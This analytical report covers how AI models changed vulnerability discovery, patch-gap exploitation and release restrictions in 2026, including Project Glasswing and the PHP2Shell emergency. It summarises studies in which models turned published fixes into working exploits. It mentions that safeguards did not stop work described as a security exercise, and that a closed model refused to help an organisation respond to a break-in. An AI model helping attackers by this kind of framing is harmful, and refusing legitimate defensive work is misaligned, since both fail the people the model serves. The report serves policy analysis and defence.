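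In early 2026, defenders had one advantage that might have made up for this. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws in Firefox than at exploiting them, and that finding a flaw cost about a tenth as much as building an exploit. The model built successful exploits in only two cases, and those worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections. A model that finds many flaws but can rarely exploit them is more useful for repair than for attack. Mythos Preview, announced in April, was far better at building exploits, so among frontier models the advantage lasted only a few months.

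### Which steps AI has made cheap

A software flaw stops causing trouble only after people have found, checked and reported it, written and released a fix, and installed that fix. AI has reduced the effort of finding flaws much more than the effort of installing fixes.

The discovery of software flaws has changed most. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws published by notable organisations in June 2026, more than three times the highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders now know about these flaws, but each needs a fix that somebody has to write and install.

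Checking reports is slower, because AI has made them easier to write without making bad ones much quicker to reject. PHP, which runs about 70% of websites, depends on a small group of volunteers and paid contractors for its security. Daubois, a member of the group, describes its workload in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026). Between 1 July and mid-October the team published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports, about seven for every published flaw, because they were duplicates, described no real vulnerability or couldn't be reproduced. Ruling out an AI-written report of a crash that never happens takes as long as confirming a real flaw. At half a day each, 106 such reports would take one person more than ten weeks.

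The team also uses AI for this work. Daybreak Red, an OpenAI model available only to approved defenders, helps the team test whether a claimed attack works and spot reports that share a cause. But a person still tries to reproduce every flaw and decides how serious it is, and the team had a backlog in October.

Reporting a flaw privately and waiting for a fix has become riskier. By custom, someone who finds a serious flaw tells the software maker privately and allows up to 90 days for a fix before going public. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports security expert Himanshu Anand's view that this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that nobody else has found the flaw. The case of PHP supports his view. On 11 August 2026, OpenAI and the security firm Calif separately reported the same underlying flaw, and a third company, Wiz, reported further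 ways to attack it on 24 August. If three friendly teams could find it within two weeks, a hostile one might have found it too. The overlap is somewhat less surprising because AI companies were already encouraging audits of PHP at the time.

AI can also repair software flaws. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in August 2025, the finalists' automated systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. These results predate the strongest models of 2026. However, the organisers chose flaws whose repairs they could test, whereas a repair outside the contest may force developers to choose which users to inconvenience.

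PHP's developers faced such a choice. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of one serious flaw in 2024. The security team drew up several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, creating a new way to knock servers offline or forcing changes to many third-party add-ons. The repair stalled repeatedly because nobody knew of a practical attack, the team made decisions by consensus, and its few experts had other work. The foundation calls this "a structural failure". After the August reports showed how dangerous the flaw was, several people worked on it full time and released a fix in ten weeks. AI helped mainly by making the danger clear, but the developers still had to choose a fix and coordinate its release.

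### Two studies of the patch gap

Once developers publish a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. The time between publication and installation is called the patch gap. It used to be fairly safe because few people could turn a fix into an exploit quickly. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released a fix.

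Xiao and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, tested how much AI shortens this work. They first gave six models 18 recent fixes to the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. Each model had three attempts per fix, each with up to three million tokens and no internet access. Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the patched flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It built working exploits for 8, the first in just under an hour and all of them in about 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two, and no other model built more than one.

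Speed matters because Mozilla develops Firefox in public, and the fixes in the study had been visible for a median of 19 days before users could get them. For the first flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, an attacker with the same model would have had an exploit 18 days before the corrected browser came out.

Xiao and colleagues then tested models on 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of the flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in total. It then built eight complete exploits for $15,700, or just under $2,000 each. Axios reports that the slowest took about 5.7 hours. No other model built a complete exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those and fully exploited one. Microsoft based these ratings on what human attackers could do, so companies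 that use them to decide which updates to install first may now choose badly.

The researchers conclude that one person could turn a month's fixes into exploits in an afternoon, which is more than they demonstrated. Mythos Preview failed to build exploits for 10 of the 18 Firefox fixes and 13 of the 21 Windows fixes. The Firefox tests covered only one component of the browser, and the Windows exploits require an attacker to already have limited access to the machine. An attacker would still need to find victims, reach them and avoid detection. Anthropic was also still restricting access to Mythos Preview in June.

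By October, attackers no longer needed that model to exploit the patch gap. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI gave the open-weight GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet released, and asked it for an attack on the complete browser. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer without any further action by the visitor. The runs cost about $1,000 each, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. No provider's safeguards stopped the work, but the researchers had described it as a security exercise.

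| | Xiao and colleagues: Firefox | Xiao and colleagues: Windows | Ament and colleagues: Firefox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview (restricted) | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| Target | 18 fixes to one component | 21 fixes to the system's core | Six complete releases |
| Successes | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Time | About 12 hours for all eight | Up to 5.7 hours each | 12 to 48 hours each |
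| AI cost per success | Not reported | About $2,000 | About $1,000 |

The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting started. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. That is about $17,000 for each of the six releases. An attacker might spend less on experiments, and the average would fall with every further release, but a beginner could not have repeated the result with only $1,000.

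The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so a future attacker would need to find another. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after the researchers spent about $100,000 on computing. They warn that such attacks might still succeed with better instructions or a stronger open model.

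These results complicate an old argument for openness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that public knowledge of software helps defenders more than attackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret and knowing about them prompts programmers to repair them. An army, by contrast, learns little by publishing a map of its minefields. Swire's argument still holds for finding and repairing flaws. But if a fix is public for 19 days before users can install it, and a model can exploit the flaw in two, attackers can benefit from the publication before users do.

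Faster releases shorten this period. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If every fix went into the next weekly release, it would be public for 3.5 days on average before users could get it. An exploit that took two days to build would then work for less than two days on average before the release, compared with 17 days if the gap were 19 days. The attacker would have to pay for a new exploit every week, which would cost about $52,000 a year at Epoch AI's price. That would discourage many individuals but not an organised gang. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers also keep fixes private until they are ready to ship.

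Releasing updates faster doesn't protect users who delay installing them. Xiao and colleagues cite Microsoft's automatic update service for companies as an example of relatively fast updating. It typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Updating other business software often takes weeks or months. Some attacks have already come sooner than that. Digital Today reports that attackers used a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a tool called Marimo in under ten hours. It is unclear from these figures whether the attackers used AI.

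### The PHP emergency

The August reports about PHP led to the largest public test so far of whether AI-assisted defenders can stay ahead of attackers. The two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let a stranger run commands on a web server. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that they had been in PHP for more than a decade. PHP's developers spent weeks preparing fixes with the largest web hosts so that many servers would be safe before the public announcement.

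Details of the PHP2Shell flaws leaked on 20 October, and the developers released fixes the next day. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 17 October. Whittaker suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

Many attempts followed, but few seem to have worked. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 22 October that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones. According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), many experts doubted that mass attacks were likely, because most of the exploits in circulation worked only under ideal laboratory conditions.

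By 29 October, the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks, Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. Dream, the company that had described the attack on Taiwan, said a Chinese group had combined one of the flaws with another to break into servers affiliated with the US government. But there was still no sign of mass exploitation, as SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* also concluded.

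The result is encouraging, but AI was only partly responsible for it. Whittaker thinks the private preparation largely worked, but that defenders were also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. A flaw that was easier to exploit might have led to thousands of break-ins during the same week. Late October was also too early to count all the victims, since skilled intruders try to stay unnoticed and many servers still lacked the fixes.

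It is also unclear what would have happened without the AI-assisted audits. Attackers might have found the flaws first and used them for months. But the flaws might also have stayed unnoticed for years, in which case the audits created an emergency that would not otherwise have happened so soon. Attackers become more likely to find old flaws first as they gain access to better models, so leaving those flaws alone is riskier than it used to be.

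Even a successful defence can be disruptive. Japanese banks took services offline during the scare, although officials there had found no successful attack. In a case like this, the offence-defence balance depends on how it is measured. Attackers made far more attempts than before, but defenders did well judging by known break-ins, and neither measure includes the disruption from the shutdowns.

### Will the flaws run out?

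The PHP case is also relevant to Mozilla's hope that defenders can find all the flaws. PHP's security team had scanned the language with Mythos earlier in 2026, yet the full danger of the 2024 problem became clear only in August. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported that PHP fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which remained because an October fix had been incomplete.

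Firefox is a similar case. Months after Mozilla fixed the 271 flaws it had found with Mythos Preview, Epoch AI's attacks used another flaw that nobody had published. This shows that one large search by a leading model doesn't secure a program for long. It doesn't prove that the first search missed the flaw, which may have been in newer code.

A falling count of newly found flaws would be better evidence that the stock is shrinking, especially if newer models searched the same old code and found little. The record of June 2026 can't settle the question, because discoveries would rise at first whether the stock was nearly exhausted or barely touched. Developers can also reduce the supply directly. Xiao and colleagues recommend rewriting important components in programming languages that rule out common memory errors, and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit. These changes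 take longer than fixing a single flaw, but they would also stop exploits for flaws nobody has found yet.

### Who can make use of cheap defence

Large software companies can use AI at nearly every step of defending their software. They own the code, employ people who can judge a model's findings, and can send updates directly to users. Some also get early access to the strongest models, for instance through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Their customers benefit without adopting AI themselves, since a Firefox user, for example, only has to restart the browser to get the fixes.

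Volunteer maintainers have less time and money, even when their software is just as important. PHP got access to leading models mostly through its foundation's connections with other organisations, which a smaller project may lack. PHP can also issue its own official identification numbers for flaws. Daubois notes that projects that rely on the code-hosting site GitHub for these numbers can wait weeks. Whittaker says that open-source projects are badly underfunded and that large technology companies pay too little for the software they depend on. For such projects, money for another experienced maintainer may do more good than a cheaper model, because they are short of people who can check reports and choose a safe repair.

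Open-weight models help defenders who have no special access. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 after a closed model refused to help it deal with a break-in. An organisation with suitable servers can also run such a model without sending details of the attack to anyone else. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders too. But Hugging Face is an AI company with unusually skilled staff, and a town council in the same position would probably have had to call in a contractor.

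Hospitals and local governments benefit least directly. They rarely write the software they use, so cheaper discovery of vulnerabilities mainly brings them more updates to test and install. Xiao and colleagues identify medical devices, industrial control systems and internet-connected appliances as slow or difficult to update. Some, such as patient monitors, can't be restarted whenever an update appears and must wait for scheduled maintenance. Others depend on a manufacturer that may take months to approve a fix.

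*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about organisations like these, which adopt new technology late. Attackers can use a better model the day it comes out, while a hospital may first need a budget, a contract and a review of how the model handles patient data. This delay could matter more than how good either side's model is. If an attacker adopts a tool immediately and a hospital takes a year, the hospital faces a year of improved attacks even if the tool eventually helps both equally.

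Cheap AI may eventually reduce this delay. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a future in which organisations use AI agents to find and repair flaws in software they bought, without waiting for the supplier. A hospital could then protect an old system whose manufacturer no longer issues updates. But an unofficial repair could make a medical device malfunction, and it may be unclear who would be responsible. The hospital would still need someone able to test the repair, so a service that tests repairs for many hospitals is more realistic than a separate team at each.

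## Whether temporary restrictions buy useful time

Since many organisations need months to install a fix, a developer might help them by holding back a dangerous model for a while. A delay of this kind is worth its cost if

harm avoided during the delay + later harm prevented by repairs made meanwhile > losses to defenders and users who go without the model

A delay does little good unless people use it to repair flaws. Otherwise attackers find the same flaws when it ends, and most of the harm comes later. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws that attackers don't know about, and its developer withholds it for four months. If software makers fix 600 of them and every user installs the fixes, attackers have 400 left. If users install only a tenth of the fixes, a typical machine still has 940, even though the public has gone without the model for just as long.

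A delay should be credited only with the repairs it made possible. Defenders would also have found and fixed flaws if the developer had sold the model to everyone, though attackers would have been using the same model to try to exploit those flaws first. A delay stops being useful once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere, even if the original developer still restricts its own.

### Project Glasswing

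On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it would not release Mythos Preview to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its launch statement, explained that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that less careful developers might soon have similar models. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Developers had delayed models before, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019, but Anthropic also let selected organisations use the withheld model to fix software flaws.

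Early findings suggested that there were many flaws to fix. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers had fixed both by the time of the announcement.

A progress update of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives two separate sets of results. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Outside security firms, helped in a few cases by Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real but agreed with the model's severity rating for only 1,094. Anthropic had reported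 an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75.

Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes another count from the same day, taken from a public page that includes flaws of every severity. It lists 97 patches for 1,596 reported flaws. Open-source maintainers had patched 6% of all the flaws reported to them and 14% of the serious ones. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* reported 97 patches for more than 10,000 flaws in open-source projects, which would mean maintainers had fixed less than 1%. That article merged two sets of results. The 10,000 flaws were in the partners' software, and Anthropic's figures don't show how many of those the partners fixed.

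Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually have to fix a flaw, some had probably released fixes without announcing them, and many had more reports than they could handle. Several asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and Anthropic had not yet managed to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

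### What maintainers had repaired by November

The first two reasons should have mattered less as time passed. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard on 2 November, by which time most of the reports from May were well past 90 days:

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
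| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers patched about 100 flaws a month over this period, while Anthropic reported about 650 a month. The number of reported but unpatched flaws therefore tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At about 100 patches a month, clearing the existing backlog would take nearly four years, or nearly two if half the reports turned out to be wrong or unimportant.

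Some of the flaws in the backlog are probably not real. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. It acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that its staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. In response, it offered a free scanner whose users sort through the results themselves. This speeds up reporting but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded.

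The security company VulnCheck drew a harsher conclusion from the same data. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, counts only 217 fixed flaws, 15 more than in early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains why the dashboard shows 629. The 217 are the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The dashboard's figure is the better measure of repair, though neither figure includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products.

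Duplicate findings jumped from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Garrity also cites this jump as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic's own models had found twice. The jump shows that the original totals were inflated, but it isn't evidence that other people found the flaws first.

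The criticism of the reports' quality is harder to dismiss. Anthropic states that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they checked only 17% of all findings, and the figure includes previously reported flaws and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had received 45 reports by early November. According to VulnCheck, 34 of these were public. Curl's maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as real but of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. Curl is one unusually well-tested project, so its results may be worse than average, but each false report still used up a maintainer's time.

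KIberblick's publisher uses AI to search for flaws on a much smaller scale, and people check every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, or 96. The publisher has an interest in praising its own service, and the projects it searched may be easier to repair. Even so, that many fixes from such a small effort suggest that careful checking can be more useful than a longer list of findings.

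### Where the head start worked

Mozilla's experience shows what a well-prepared defender could do with early access. Of the 271 Firefox flaws it fixed in one release with Mythos Preview's help, Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In April it fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview found roughly 310 of them, and other AI models, older testing methods and outside researchers found the rest. Because Firefox has several layers of protection, a high-severity flaw may not be enough on its own to let an attacker take over a user's computer. But attackers combine such flaws, so fixing 180 at once makes their work harder.

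The model was only part of the reason. Mozilla had already built a system that used the older Opus 4.6 to search for flaws, test them and pass them to the right engineers, so it only had to swap in the new model. More than 100 people then contributed code to the repairs, and few volunteer projects could assemble a team like that.

For patching flaws, owning the code may matter more than having the best model. In May, Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy. That is over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in the Glasswing scan. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies repairing their own software, without having to wait for volunteers. The comparison ignores severity, and companies may have chosen the easiest repairs. Still, it suggests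 that much of the repair work did not depend on access to Mythos Preview.

Among the other partners, the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in one release, and Oracle was repairing flaws several times faster than before. Outsiders cannot calculate how much protection the delay produced in total without a count from each partner, but it is certainly more than the 629 open-source patches.

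### Was Mythos Preview really ahead?

The security expert Bruce Schneier was unconvinced by the May results. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing the details, that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Mythos Preview was no better at finding flaws than other models. If the last point is right, withholding Mythos Preview kept little from attackers.

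Anthropic had a good reason to withhold some of the data, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. For each finding, its ledger lists a hash, which is a code computed from the full description. Once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A match proves that the company had written the finding down by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or important. The ledger also covers only open-source software, so outsiders still can't check the partners' 10,000 flaws.

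Some evidence supports Schneier's claim about other models. Aspen Digital reports that the researcher Niels Provos reproduced some of Mythos Preview's findings by connecting Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to well-designed software tools. The security start-up Aisle claims that it used widely available models to match or beat Mythos Preview in some open-source projects. But reproducing a known result is easier than finding it first. One reader of Schneier's blog also objected that if the data is too incomplete to prove that Mythos Preview is better, it can't prove the opposite either.

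The model's skill at exploiting flaws is a stronger reason to restrict it than its skill at finding them. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* makes this distinction, noting that attackers have historically exploited only 5% to 6% of known flaws because building an attack took so much expert time. In Anthropic's patch-gap tests, only Mythos Preview built complete exploits from the Windows fixes. Anthropic was testing its own product, but AISI also saw a large advance in tests on its simulated networks.

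The case for the delay is stronger if other models were nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Defenders outside the programme could still have found most of their flaws with commercially available models, while attackers would have lacked a tool for turning flaws into break-ins. But this would also weaken the claim that partners needed Mythos Preview to make their repairs.

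VulnCheck also questions the danger, since it has linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The low number could mean that the head start worked or that most of the flaws were never useful to attackers. To tell which, researchers could compare the exploitation rate for these flaws with the rate for flaws of the same severity that other people reported during the same months.

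### Did open models make the restriction pointless?

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged company boards and executives to prepare for AI-assisted attacks within months. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious actors. Uren agreed, calling the attempt "an unwinnable battle", because open-weight models were already good enough for ordinary hacking and skilled researchers were getting better at using them to find flaws. Uren argued that governments should therefore plan for a world in which everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 at home, and focus on securing networks.

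Uren is persuasive about the eventual outcome but expects it too soon. The evidence was that open models had nearly matched the best models of late 2025, and Mythos Preview was much more capable than those. In July, the British and American testing institutes gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 a set of 41 exploit-building tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. Attackers who relied on open models therefore still lacked an important skill a month after Uren declared the debate moot.

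The gap shrank in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. It may not have fully matched Mythos Preview, but it gave anyone who downloaded it much of the same ability four to five months after Anthropic's announcement. Attackers may have had other options sooner. In late April, OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, a comparable advance, though with safeguards. Just Security reports that at least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. The restriction therefore slowed most attackers for a few months, but probably not all of the capable ones.

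The delay was shorter than Anthropic had planned for. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 came from only one developer, but a single open release is enough to end the delay for attackers. Most assessments reviewed in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington research centre CSIS, held that China already had such models or would have them in slightly under a year.

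### Who had to wait

Giving early access only to selected defenders leaves others out. Just Security observes that schools, hospitals and utilities can't afford the best defences, and that many may move to services run by the few companies with early access. Those that moved would be more secure, but a few large firms would become responsible for even more of the internet. European governments also wondered why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security.

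At first, the restriction covered information as well as the model. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its disclosure policy in May amid pressure from lawmakers and others, who feared that smaller organisations would miss important findings. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to the company, saying that no contract should stop an organisation from warning others about an urgent danger.

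A good reply to the charge of favouritism is that giving the model first to the makers of widely used software spreads the benefit further than giving it to the same number of hospitals, since one fix to Linux or Firefox can reach all its users. But such fixes don't help a hospital with badly configured accounts or equipment it can't update.

In June Anthropic also widened the group, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare companies. The new members reportedly included NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). About 200 then had access to tools of this quality, but Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need it.

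A later change partly closed this gap. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products in which the model works in the background and the customer receives only a result, such as a suggested patch or a security alert. The customer can't ask it to build an exploit. This is better than withholding the model, because it helps more defenders without giving them, or anyone who steals their accounts, direct control of the model. But Anthropic introduced these products on 21 August, when the head start over open models was almost over. A company that had built them before the April announcement could have protected many more organisations during the delay.

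### Three other restrictions

The US government tried a different kind of restriction on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department limited exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. It lifted the order on 30 June. That same month, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which was weaker than the restricted models and didn't replace them, but gave foreign users a capable alternative that no American agency could withdraw.

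GMT8 Press' *Cybersecurity leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that within days, a group of security professionals led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government to lift the restrictions. They argued that the weakness Amazon researchers had found also existed in other leading models. *An open letter*, which the group signed, adds that Fable's protections against hacking were so strict that security staff joked about them on launch day, and that Chinese open models were only months behind. Anthropic later published tests of the same technique on less capable commercial models.

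The order does badly on every part of the test. If several models shared the weakness, restricting two of them prevented little harm. The government set up no repair programme for those 18 days, and defenders lost access to useful tools. Officials may have known something they did not publish, and pressing Anthropic to fix the weakness could have had some value. But restricting one company's models barely delays a danger that its competitors' models also pose.

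Z.ai's delay was shorter and had much smaller downsides. When it launched GLM-5.3 in August, the company offered the model through its own service but held back the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested it. Z.ai had reason to be careful, because in its own tests the model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for building attacks, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2, though Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the scores support his concern.

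Z.ai's two-week delay was about as long as maintainers took, on average, to patch one serious flaw from Glasswing, which left no time for users to install the patch. The delay was meant for evaluating the model, so any repairs would have been a by-product. It caused little disruption because customers could use the service in the meantime, and the tests could have justified it by giving Z.ai grounds to postpone the release further. Every future fix gives attackers something new to study, so only faster updates, not two extra weeks, can protect users from attacks on the patch gap.

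OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved defenders use capable models with fewer refusals, while other customers use versions with stricter safeguards. Unlike a delay, this approach takes little away from ordinary users and lets defenders start work as soon as they pass the checks. PHP's security team, for example, used one of OpenAI's restricted models to sort through its reports. The weak point is the vetting, which has to keep attackers out without excluding small organisations that can't spare anyone for the paperwork.

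Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Since 6 October, its verification programme has offered security professionals three levels of access, and it has placed the Glasswing members in one of them. A developer can keep such restrictions on a closed model indefinitely, but they stop keeping the capability from attackers once an equally good open model appears.

| Restriction | How long it held | Repair work during it | Main cost |
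|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Four to five months before a strong open-weight rival | Extensive, mostly at large software makers | Most defenders had to use weaker models |
| US export order | 18 days | None attached to the order | Defenders lost tools |
| GLM-5.3's weights | About two weeks | Testing by vetted partners | Small, because the service was on sale |
| OpenAI's vetted access | No fixed end | Continuing work by approved defenders | Paperwork, and refusals for those without approval |

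### The August letter and the time already used

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, describes "a limited window" and assigns work to four groups. The signatories say every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses, using cheaper models for broad searches and frontier models for the hardest problems. Security companies should help operators of essential services install defences and check that they work. Governments should pay for this where the operators can't, and AI companies should provide access, money and training.

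The letter's advice is sensible, and the signatories include companies able to act on it. These companies also sell many of the products they recommend. The letter contains no sums of money, deadlines or targets, so nobody can later check whether a signatory did its part. It suggests measuring progress by how many organisations have protection, how fast they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but gives no starting figures.

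The letter also came late, almost five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview and around the same time as the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Defenders still had time to prepare for stronger open models, but much of the head start from Glasswing was gone.

Governments had begun to act by then. An executive order of 2 June led to new rules on which flaws US federal agencies should fix first, and on 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for reports of software flaws. Aspen Digital welcomes both but notes that the government had not explained how Gold Eagle would check fixes or help organisations that lack the staff to install them. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits also started a programme in June to help secure open-source software.

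Organisations did not speed up installation to match. The US cyber security agency keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Aspen Digital reports that the median time to fully resolve a flaw on that list has risen from 32 days to 43. Organisations may have had more flaws to deal with, so the rise doesn't show that they were trying less hard. But people who run the software may not benefit from getting a fix sooner if they then take longer to install it.

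Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could not have prevented the attacks that NCSC reported in the autumn, because they used familiar weaknesses and didn't depend on its capabilities. The months of warning could have helped if more organisations had used them to install old fixes and secure their accounts.

Glasswing probably still passes the test. The restriction lasted a few months, most defenders had other good models in the meantime, and the makers of some of the most widely used software fixed many serious flaws before attackers had a comparable open model. This judgement depends on whether the partners fixed a large share of the 10,000 flaws they found. Mozilla's record makes that plausible but doesn't prove it.

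A longer delay would have helped open-source software much less. At the pace between May and November, each extra month would have produced about 100 more patches, while the list of unpatched reports grew by more than 500. The maintainers lacked people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic's largest contributions, $100 million in April and a $35 million fund in August, were credits for using its models. Its $4 million in cash donations at the launch would pay 40 maintainers $100,000 each for one year.

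## Whether society adapts before a capability becomes cheap

People can do more than repair software while a dangerous capability is still restricted. A capability that is alarming when new may do little harm once it is cheap, because by then people are warier, institutions have changed their rules and engineers have built protections. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give the example of road safety in the UK, where collisions between cars and pedestrians rose, then fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. But they also note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. By comparison, open-weight models have recently matched closed ones at hacking within months.

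### Where adaptation can act

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing which capabilities exist or how widely they spread. Refusal training and delayed releases don't count, because they change the model or who can use it. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway.

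The framework follows a capability through five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Adaptation acts on the last three. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less attractive, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage after it has succeeded. The paper illustrates this with a criminal who uses AI to write tailored phishing emails:

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
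|---|---|---|
| Use | The criminal sends the emails to an arms manufacturer's staff | Avoidance: make staff contact details harder to find, and punishment more likely |
| Initial harm | An email works, and the criminal gets into confidential files | Defence: train staff, flag suspicious emails, and require a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files |
| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses | Remedy: keep misleading documents among the real ones, and discourage people with the relevant know-how from working for that state |

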